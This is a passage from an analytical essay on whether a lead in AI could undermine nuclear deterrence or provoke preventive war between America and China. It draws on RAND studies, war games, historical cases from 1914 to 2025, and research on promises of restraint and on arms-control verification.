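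A military attacker would have to get into an isolated network, stay hidden until the day of the attack, and then disable several independent systems at once. The test measured none of these abilities. It also involved few attempts, and twelve successes in a row are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. That rate would be high enough for a thief but dangerously low for a state planning to disarm a nuclear power.

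Still, the institute regards its results as a minimum, since better tools or a human partner could improve them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, found that the model solved 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the most difficult category. Together, the two tests give governments good reason to check their nuclear systems urgently but don't show that AI can break into them.

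### A first strike that is good enough

An attacker might settle for destroying most of a rival's nuclear weapons. Many academics think this would be pointless, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal could devastate America. But American governments have long believed in damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Its supporters also think that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable.

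Imperfect measures can be more effective in combination. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads that can reach America. A strike that destroyed 90% of them would leave 30, and missile defences that stopped 90% of those would let three through. If both measures were only 80% effective, 12 would get through. No president could know in advance which figure was right, and Winter-Levy points out that how much damage to accept is a political question that can't be settled by technology.

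More accurate weapons could also make a disarming strike easier for an American government to contemplate. Pimpale argues that precise warheads with small explosions might reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands. The government would still have to worry about any enemy warheads that survived.

An AI lead that greatly reduced a rival's ability to retaliate is a more realistic danger than one that made a perfect first strike possible. In Fearon's auction, a country that expected three warheads in retaliation instead of 300 could bid higher. China might then have to give way in a dispute over Taiwan even if America did not intend to attack China. Fearon expects China to respond to such a threat with better-protected forces, which would be expensive and could create new dangers.

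### The limits of superintelligence

Fearon's argument is most convincing for methods of attack that people already understand. He objects to debates that assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect anyone against such an AI. Even a superintelligence would have limits. For instance, it could not predict which route a general would choose by tossing a coin in private, or reliably forecast the outcome of a war. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

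Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine. This is a fair objection to ruling out a decisive advantage, but it gives no reason to think one is likely. Delaney takes the possibility of such an advantage seriously, but still thinks speculative attempts to disable a nuclear arsenal would probably leave some warheads usable, potentially dozens.

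### How long a lead would last

A country with a temporary advantage has to use it before its rivals catch up or find a defence, and copying shortens the time available. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Haigh expects models anyone can download to reach, during 2027, the level seen in the Zero Energy test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so on that estimate its lead over downloadable models would last about 13 months at most.

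Espionage could shorten a lead further. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let America build general AI first, steal what it could, and then try to use it better than America does. Attacking American laboratories would be counterproductive under that strategy. But China would still need chips to run a stolen model, and Delaney notes that its shortage of computing power might leave it uncompetitive even if it had the same models as America.

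Armed forces take a long time to turn inventions into usable weapons. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production methods and thousands of decisions about how to use it. This delays the leader, but it can also delay rivals' responses. Winter-Levy argues that the danger depends on whether AI gives the leader new advantages faster than its rivals can adapt.

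A rival can see a country building interceptors or placing sensors throughout the sea, but it may not notice when AI gets better at analysing intelligence the country already collects. The table uses invented figures to show why this matters.

| | New sensors and interceptors | Better analysis of existing intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Leader can use the advantage after | 60 months | 6 months |
| Rival notices after | 12 months | 18 months |
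| Rival then needs | 36 months | 12 months |
| Result | The rival is ready 12 months early | The rival is exposed for 24 months |

A careful rival would act before it detected an American breakthrough. It could build more launchers and decoys now, in case America had already made one. This would make its forces safer, but it would also look like an arms build-up to Washington.

### AI that speeds up AI research

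All these estimates of how quickly rivals catch up come from a period when people did most AI research. A lead could last much longer if AI took over that work and each generation helped to build the next. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of this process had arguably begun, because AI coding agents now had a crucial role in AI engineering. The Zero Energy models also did original security research, in which they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools.

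AI's ability to help engineers and attack networks is a sign that it can speed up research, but running an AI research programme alone is a different task. An AI that writes code quickly may still have to wait for computing power to test it. If copying also becomes faster, a rival might keep up for longer than the leader expects.

A lead of a given length becomes more valuable as progress accelerates. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, it had estimated eight months. At the faster rate, the models of a country seven months ahead could reliably complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's could, compared with 1.8 times at the slower rate.

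The effect would be much larger if AI accelerated technology in general. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, without an agreement to slow down, AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress. If the leader could also manufacture and deploy its inventions that quickly, its rivals might have no time for the countermeasures that Fearon's argument relies on. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could change their conclusion, although they expect testing, military planning and political caution to slow its effects.

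The published arguments therefore make a decisive lead look unlikely while progress is gradual, but they are much less reassuring if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Today's lead of months does not come close to removing China's ability to retaliate, but that is weak evidence about what a lead of the same length would mean if AI did most of the research.

### What the rival believes

China would decide whether to attack based on its beliefs about American AI, which could be wrong. If America's lead were decisive but China didn't realise it, America might gain control without a fight. But as Mueller warns, China might attack if it wrongly thought the lead was decisive. America could also make a mistake, by trusting an AI system that wrongly reported finding every Chinese missile.

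If Fearon's argument convinced Beijing, it could reassure Beijing more than an American promise would. Beliefs also affect decisions short of war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that countries' beliefs about technological progress affect the risks they take in adding AI to their nuclear forces.

Chinese leaders may not think about AI in these terms. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They may worry more about familiar threats. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay from autumn 2026, mentions that China's state security minister had just written that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. A government can believe its infrastructure is at risk without expecting to lose its nuclear deterrent.

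Fear could still make nuclear forces more dangerous long before anyone built a weapon that justified the fear. Pimpale expects worried governments to enlarge their arsenals and plan to launch as soon as they detect an attack. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), which summarises Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument, adds that a government worried about its command systems may cut the number of steps needed to launch. These changes would make a country harder to disarm but leave less time to discover that an alarm was false.

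## Whether a rival that is falling behind attacks

A government that expects to fall behind can build up its own forces, find allies, steal the technology or hope that the leading country stumbles. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined when such a government might attack instead, and judged the probability of war to be low. Past cases mostly support their judgment, but few closely resemble the contest between America and China.

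### What pushes a government to attack

Burdette and Demelash ask what governments would do if rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) continued, leaving aside whether anyone can build it. In their framework, the pressure to attack depends on four variables. For each variable, the table gives an example of something that could ease the pressure.

| Variable | When the pressure is high | What could ease it |
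|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect it to be large, fast and lasting | Slower progress, or an agreed limit |
| How well an attack would work | The rival's programme depends on a few fragile sites | Spare data centres in several places |
| What an attack would cost | The rival cannot hit back hard | Nuclear forces that would survive a first strike |
| Whether conflict looks inevitable | Leaders expect war or ruinous demands later anyway | A believable promise of restraint |

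*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which RAND later published, finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages (quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). The danger increases if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first country to develop AGI to keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

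A badly frightened government may still hold back if it doubts that an attack would work, and the risk of nuclear war gives it another reason to wait.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash concluded that war was unlikely, but that a country was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is plausible because a country that already has AGI knows that the technology works, while a country trying to prevent a rival's monopoly has to act on a forecast. AGI might also give its owner better ways to attack.

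If they are right, the greater danger may come from the leader. If America had just built AGI and China was about to catch up, America might be more tempted to attack than China had been. A promise never to threaten China's survival would not rule out bombing its data centres, but the mutual pledge Mazarr proposes, not to attack each other's AI programmes, would.

Some Americans already discuss such an attack. In August 2026, CNAS, a Washington think tank, published a report by Jacob Stokes that assumes AGI is imminent or already exists. Stokes wrote that in some circumstances Washington should consider striking the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China had finished it, but warned that the government would have to weigh the risk of a general war. Chinese officials can read the report, and it gives them a reason to hide their best work.

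### How much depends on belief

In the 2025 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Burdette and three RAND colleagues also considered other routes to war. Opinions on preventive war over AI vary widely. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of the range and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end.

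Burdette and Demelash do describe conditions in which leaders might risk an attack. Leaders would have to believe that AGI was about to leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. The second belief is hard to hold when the target has nuclear weapons, unless the attack is small or secret enough that the target might not retaliate.

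Uncertainty about how large or how close the danger is could make leaders either more or less likely to attack, according to a study of past power shifts and nuclear proliferation summarised in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

Nuclear weapons do not always make governments cautious. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. President John F. Kennedy took that risk even though his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought Soviet missiles in Cuba made little difference to the military balance. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that several advisers wanted. This suggests that a frightened nuclear power may well accept a high risk of war and still avoid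 firing first.

Because so much depends on what leaders believe, warning them about AGI could itself be dangerous. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy, because keeping governments ignorant seems reckless, but leaders who fully accept that AI could transform the balance of power are the most likely to attack. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger warns that "self-induced fears" about AGI could make countries behave unpredictably.

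### What war games can show

RAND has also built a game called Breakwater, introduced in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), to study what leads competitors in AI to attack, how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the contest more stable. In the game, America and China are in a race, and either side may attack parts of the other's AI industry to protect its own lead or stop the other from reaching AGI first. Players can use cyberattacks, military force and other means beyond normal peacetime competition. RAND describes its findings from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses, so Breakwater does not yet provide an estimate of how likely an attack is.

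An older game, *Intelligence Rising*, produced more alarming results. Its players lead governments and companies through several years of AI development. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years, and found that countries falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict (cited in Katzke and Futerman). Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect such a country to feel justified in attacking if no treaty already protects other states' autonomy, because it could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. This is another reason to promise restraint early.

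*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise in which players' beliefs mattered. Participants advised a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, as Burdette and Demelash's framework predicts.

A crisis game can also show how one side misunderstands the other. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls helping to organise a private simulation with American and Chinese teams. The Chinese saw preparations for combat in moves that the Americans thought signalled restraint. The game was not about AI, but an American safety pause or a move to protect data centres could easily cause the same confusion.

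These games can't be used to estimate how often real governments would attack. Players know that nobody will die, and a game that squeezes years into a day leaves little time for second thoughts or quiet diplomacy. The designers also decide how powerful AI will be. If the first country to build superintelligence wins everything, players who are behind have little to lose by fighting. Games are better for comparisons. If RAND ran Breakwater many times and changed only what the players believed about the pace of AI, it could learn whether expecting fast progress made them more likely to attack.

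### Strong states that attacked weaker ones

Governments have sometimes attacked to stop a weaker enemy from catching up. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, it had far better aircraft than Iraq and, by most accounts, nuclear weapons of its own. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. His government said it acted before the reactor was running because bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and Begin thought that no Israeli government could attack under those conditions.

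All four of Burdette and Demelash's variables favoured an attack when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin expected an Iraqi nuclear bomb to change the balance of power permanently. Iraq's nuclear programme depended heavily on one building. Iraq was already fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate. It had also sent troops against Israel in three wars. The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, but Israel faced few other consequences.

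The benefit is less certain. The raid destroyed the reactor, but in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that it also strengthened Saddam Hussein's wish for nuclear weapons. Iraq had only been drifting towards a bomb before the attack, she argued, and began a much more determined secret programme afterwards.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, or even a few months. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah in 2024, which made an attack less risky. On 22 June, American bombers hit three nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. President Trump said that the attack had "obliterated" them. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the programme had been delayed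 by only months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, but it had no nuclear weapons to deter either attacker. The strikes did not settle the dispute, and by March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. AI facilities had become targets in a war, although Iran was not trying to stop America from building AGI.

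In both cases, the attacker could strike again if its enemy rebuilt, so a delay of a year or two was worthwhile. An attack on Chinese or American data centres would be harder to repeat, because a nuclear power would have had time to prepare its response.

Whether a country attacks a rival depends on their relations as well as on strength. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) that between 1941 and 2000, states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if they had fought its owner before, if its owner was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. America and China fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but they trade heavily with each other, whereas Israel did not trade heavily with Iraq or Iran.

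### Japan in 1941 and Germany in 1914

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is the clearest case of a country starting a war because it feared falling behind. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in America. Officials applied the freeze so strictly that it became an oil embargo, which some historians think went further than Roosevelt intended.

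In 1941 Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years, and less if it fought. Its navy had about 70% of the tonnage of the American fleet. But America had begun an enormous shipbuilding programme in 1940, and Japanese planners expected that figure to fall to about 30% by 1944. At a conference with the emperor on 5 November 1941, the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, warned that the armed forces would run out of oil and said he feared Japan would become "a third-class nation after two or three years if we just sat tight".

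Few Japanese leaders were confident of winning. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned Pearl Harbor, had warned that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. The American economy was more than five times as large as Japan's. Japan attacked on 7 December because its leaders thought their chances would only get worse and hoped early victories would make America accept a compromise.

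Japan had an alternative to war, since America would have resumed oil sales if Japan withdrew from Indochina and China. Its leaders regarded withdrawal as a humiliating surrender of everything they had fought for, and they doubted that American demands would stop there. A government that has to choose between a bad war and a bad peace may choose war, even if a better-informed one would not.

Historians often cite Germany in 1914 as well. That spring, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Russia would complete its rearmament within two or three years. He thought Germany should fight while it still had a good chance of winning. Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered, because Germany also wanted to support Austria-Hungary and hoped for a time that Russia would stay out. Germany was still stronger than Russia and expected to lose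 its advantage, while Japan was already much weaker than America.

### Governments that held back

For four years after August 1945, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without risking nuclear retaliation, and some Americans wanted it to. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country could become a threat.

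America's advantage was smaller than it looked. The country had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a Pentagon study led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The study concluded that the attack would not by itself bring surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun much of western Europe.

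American leaders also thought they had more time. On 20 September 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb three weeks earlier. Moral objections mattered too. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. President Harry Truman rejected the idea in a broadcast days later, calling preventive war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries".

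The Soviet Union's behaviour in those years may be a better guide to China today. Joseph Stalin faced a hostile country with a weapon he did not have, and he reportedly told his scientists in August 1945 that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. But he did not attack America. Instead he ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, used spies to copy the American design, and kept a large army within reach of western Europe. In 1948, still without a bomb, he felt secure enough to risk blockading West Berlin.

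The United States faced a similar decision about China. In 1963 John F. Kennedy's administration asked Moscow whether it would help stop China's nuclear programme, but did not win its cooperation. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month.

In 1969, the Soviet Union considered attacking China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the Ussuri river in March. On 18 August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. China had a few dozen nuclear weapons at most and no missile that could reach Moscow.

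The Soviet government never ordered the attack, for several possible reasons. The Americans made clear that they did not want China crushed. Soviet planners could not be certain of destroying every Chinese weapon, and might have faced a long war against the world's most populous country. Historians still dispute whether Moscow seriously meant to attack or was trying to frighten Beijing into negotiating. If it was a bluff, it partly worked, because the two prime ministers met at Beijing airport on 11 September and border talks began in October.

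### Two offers that failed

The United States twice tried to calm the Soviet Union by offering to give up or share an advantage. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only in stages, after the controls were working.

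This meant that the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while America still had a monopoly. If the agreement then collapsed, only American scientists would know how to build a bomb. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June that countries should first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, with controls to follow. Each government wanted the other to give up its protection first. America tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, which probably made agreement harder.

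A better plan might have failed too, since Stalin's bomb programme was already under way and he was reluctant to let foreigners inspect Soviet industry. He would also have had to trust an authority in which America's friends would probably have a majority. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

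In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused America of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. Reagan later offered to share the technology, and repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986. He argued that a shield shared by both countries would threaten neither.

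Gorbachev said he could not take Reagan's offer to share the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) seriously, because America would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. Reagan probably meant what he said, but he was promising that some later president would hand over the country's most valuable military technology. America's existing export controls gave Gorbachev evidence that this would not happen. The two leaders came close to agreeing on huge cuts in nuclear weapons, but the summit failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

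The Soviet Union eventually became less worried about SDI because it grew confident that the missile shield would not work. Soviet scientists had argued for years that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. The physicist Andrei Sakharov said so publicly in February 1987, and at the end of that month Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on medium-range missiles depend on limits to SDI. He and Reagan signed the treaty in December. Soviet confidence that the shield would fail did more for the agreement than the American promise to share it.

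A smaller promise worked better. To end the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. No American president invaded Cuba during the rest of the Cold War. Anyone could see whether America was keeping this promise, and breaking it would have risked another confrontation with a nuclear power. Rivals could not see whether the leader was keeping a promise about superintelligence, and breaking it might not carry a similar risk if the leader had already gained a decisive lead.

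### Who attacked, and when

| Possible attacker and target | Attacker's position | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | Ahead, but expecting to fall behind | No | War |
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | Weaker and falling further behind | No | Attack |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Ahead, with a monopoly to lose | No | No attack |
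| Soviet Union and United States, 1945–49 | Behind, but catching up | Yes | No attack |
| United States and China, 1964 | Far ahead | No | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Far ahead | Yes, a few | No attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Ahead | No | Attack |
| Soviet Union and United States, 1983–87 | Afraid of losing its deterrent | Yes | No attack |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Far ahead | No | Attack |

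Every country that was attacked lacked nuclear weapons, which is good news for America and China. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China even before they had nuclear weapons, so the weapons can't be the whole explanation. Both were huge countries with large armies, and bombing a few sites would not have ended a war with either. America and China are at least as hard to defeat today.

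Since 1945, the governments that attacked were the stronger ones. This fits Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a country is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. Japan was the only weaker country that attacked. It was also the only country in the table with a vital supply running out, as it could not produce the oil it needed. China today looks more like the Soviet Union of 1945, which could build its own bomb, than like Japan, because China can make its own chips, copy American models and keep improving its own models.

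Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, and they are not a random sample. People remember wars and famous crises better than the many times a government worried about a rival and did nothing, so the table probably exaggerates how often frightened governments attack. But the table has only three cases in which the target already had nuclear weapons. None of them led to an attack, but that result is statistically compatible with a true attack rate as high as 63%. Two of the three also involve the same pair of countries, so they are not really independent.

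Strategists worry most about a rival becoming convinced that its nuclear deterrent is about to become useless, but no nuclear power has ever been convinced of this. The Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent to lose in 1945, and by 1987 it had good reason to think that the US Strategic Defense Initiative would not take its deterrent away.

In each of these attacks, leaders thought they were running out of time. Begin wanted to bomb the Osirak reactor before it started up, Tojo was counting the months until Japan ran out of oil, and Netanyahu said that an Iranian bomb could be months away. Moltke thought Germany had two or three years. If Americans say their lead will be unassailable by a particular date, they could give Beijing a similar deadline. And if America blocked every way for China to catch up, including making its own chips, China's position would become more like Japan's.

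## Whether a leader can prove its intentions without giving away its lead

A leader can tell a frightened rival that it means no harm, but such assurances are easy to give, so the rival has little reason to rely on them. Letting the rival inspect for itself is more convincing, though a rival that sees enough to feel safe may also learn how to catch up or where to attack.

### Whether people believe promises of restraint

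Power makes a promise of restraint harder to believe. For *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about a hypothetical crisis over islands that both China and Japan claim. China made a threat and promised restraint if America gave way. The researchers varied China's power and its record of keeping such promises. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more believable and its promises less believable. A record of restraint made the promises more believable, and respondents were more willing to give way when they believed both the threat and the promise.

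*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which whatever a state does to strengthen its threats weakens its promise to spare those who comply. The United States would face this dilemma if it tightened its chip controls and announced a policy of restraint in the same month.

*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) found that a bad record lowered belief in China's promises by about 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Cebul and colleagues registered their tests in advance and reported all of them, so they did not just pick a lucky result. They found no sign that a country's record matters less when the country is more powerful. If that is right, it is good news for a dominant America, but surveys often miss such differences unless they are large.

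In May 2024 Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some of them, chosen at random, also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments. For China, reading this lowered the average rating by 0.40 points and the share of respondents likely to believe such commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell by only 0.16 points. The share fell by 5 percentage points, which could have been chance.

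A public promise constrains a leader only if breaking it would hurt the leader, and Takei's results suggest that the leader would mainly lose the trust of people whose help it no longer needed. If people elsewhere judge countries as Takei's American respondents did, the Chinese public would trust America much less after a broken promise, but America would hardly need their trust after dominating China. America's allies, whose help it might still want, would be more forgiving. Takei's respondents also remained willing to cooperate on shared problems with a country whose promises they doubted.

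Voters at home might punish a broken promise instead. Takei cites two experiments in which voters disapproved of a leader who broke a commitment to stay out of a conflict or keep the peace. Takei also co-wrote and cites a later study that failed to replicate one of these experiments. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that people dislike inconsistency in politicians generally, so their disapproval may be weak evidence of how much they value their country's reputation.

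Democracies may have no special advantage in proving their intentions. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, surveyed 1,404 Americans about a threat from a foreign country. The respondents recognised that backing down would hurt the foreign leader politically at home, but they expected it to hurt a dictator about as much as an elected leader. Like Quek's earlier tests of costly signals, this experiment concerned threats, and promises of restraint may work differently.

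America's political divisions may make its promises even less believable. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* summarises research by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, who find that polarisation among Americans lowers foreign trust in the United States whichever party holds power. Their research is about nuclear commitments, but a promise about AI would also have to outlast several elections.

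In their experiments, Cebul, Takei and their colleagues questioned ordinary Americans, who had nothing at stake and only a few minutes to think. Chinese leaders would have intelligence reports, advisers and decades of experience with Washington, and they could lose their state if they guessed wrong. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what makes a promise more believable than of how much it would reassure Beijing.

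Past leaders seem to have judged America mainly by what it did. Cebul and colleagues cite research on Mao Zedong, who dismissed American promises of restraint after American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950. They also describe how Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's early nuclear programme in 2003 after he asked for and received assurances that America would not press for his overthrow. America intervened militarily against his government in 2011. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises leaders to expect actions to outweigh words whenever the two conflict.

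### The trade-off between transparency and security

If a leader's words are weak evidence of its intentions, it can let its rival monitor what it does. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that good enough monitoring would make trust unnecessary, because each side would see any cheating at once and could respond. In their model, an agreement could then hold even if cheating offered a quick route to a decisive weapon. The side watching for cheating would be no worse off than without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

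Such agreements are rare because monitoring also reveals things that have nothing to do with the agreement. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman describe two limits on openness, which they measure as the chance that monitoring catches a violation. If that chance is below some minimum, the monitored state will cheat. If it is above some maximum, monitoring will reveal so much that the other state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

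For example, suppose America would gain 80 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if inspectors caught it. It would expect to gain from cheating unless the inspectors had at least an 80% chance of catching it. Suppose also that America can safely give up no more than two months of its lead. The table compares sealed instruments, which report only whether there has been a violation, with inspectors who walk around a laboratory. The figures are invented.

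| Level of inspection | Chance of catching a violation | Lead lost to human inspectors | Lead lost to sealed instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50% | 1 month | None |
| Thorough | 80% | 4 months | 1 month |
| Near total | 95% | 7 months | 3 months |

No agreement is possible with human inspectors, because the only level of inspection America could accept is too weak to deter cheating. Sealed instruments allow a thorough inspection that satisfies both sides. The more decisive AI looks, the more intrusive the inspections have to be. If cheating would gain America only 20, for example, a 50% chance of detection would be enough to deter it, and human inspectors could provide that.

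Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but failed to convince America of this. It kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, whom America was trying to overthrow. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

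Coe and Vaynman are probably too confident that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. Cebul and colleagues quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that Washington also refused to promise Saddam he could stay in power if he gave up the weapons. Even perfect inspections would not have given him that promise.

In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to check compliance with an arms treaty while limiting what inspectors learned about each side's missile technology. The United States had proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities "anytime anywhere", but then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on the same terms. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check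 whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without learning the technical details of the permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, but thought the inspections would still catch enough of them.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could help if both sides trusted it to keep their secrets. They also expect open societies to find agreements easier, because outsiders can already learn a lot about them. This openness helps a democracy reassure a rival, but it also gives the democracy a reason to resent a rival that is more secretive. During the Cold War, America believed that its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it pressed for inspections, which the more secretive Soviet Union resisted.

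### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman later worked with Tristan Volpe on why some technologies are so much harder to control than others. Their *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines 24 weapons technologies, looking at whether outsiders could tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armies and economies used it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals secrets about many other things.

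| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the superpowers agreed limits | Warships, aircraft and tanks: many agreements, with inspections limited or absent |
| **Military uses hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

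Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Satellites entered this category in the 1970s, as their uses spread and the same spacecraft became able to repair or sabotage a satellite. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk" to American secrets.

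They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, but this is a forecast, because their data include only technologies that are weapons or carry them. They left out technologies such as electricity that improve weapons, partly because states have gained less from limiting those. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they describe AI as this kind of technology. The history of satellites and drones is therefore a reason to worry about AI, though it isn't a close precedent.

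That chapter rejects copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because the agency's inspections of nuclear plants reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces. It proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members would put digital watermarks in military systems or run them on special chips and separate networks. They would sell advanced military AI only to countries that did the same.

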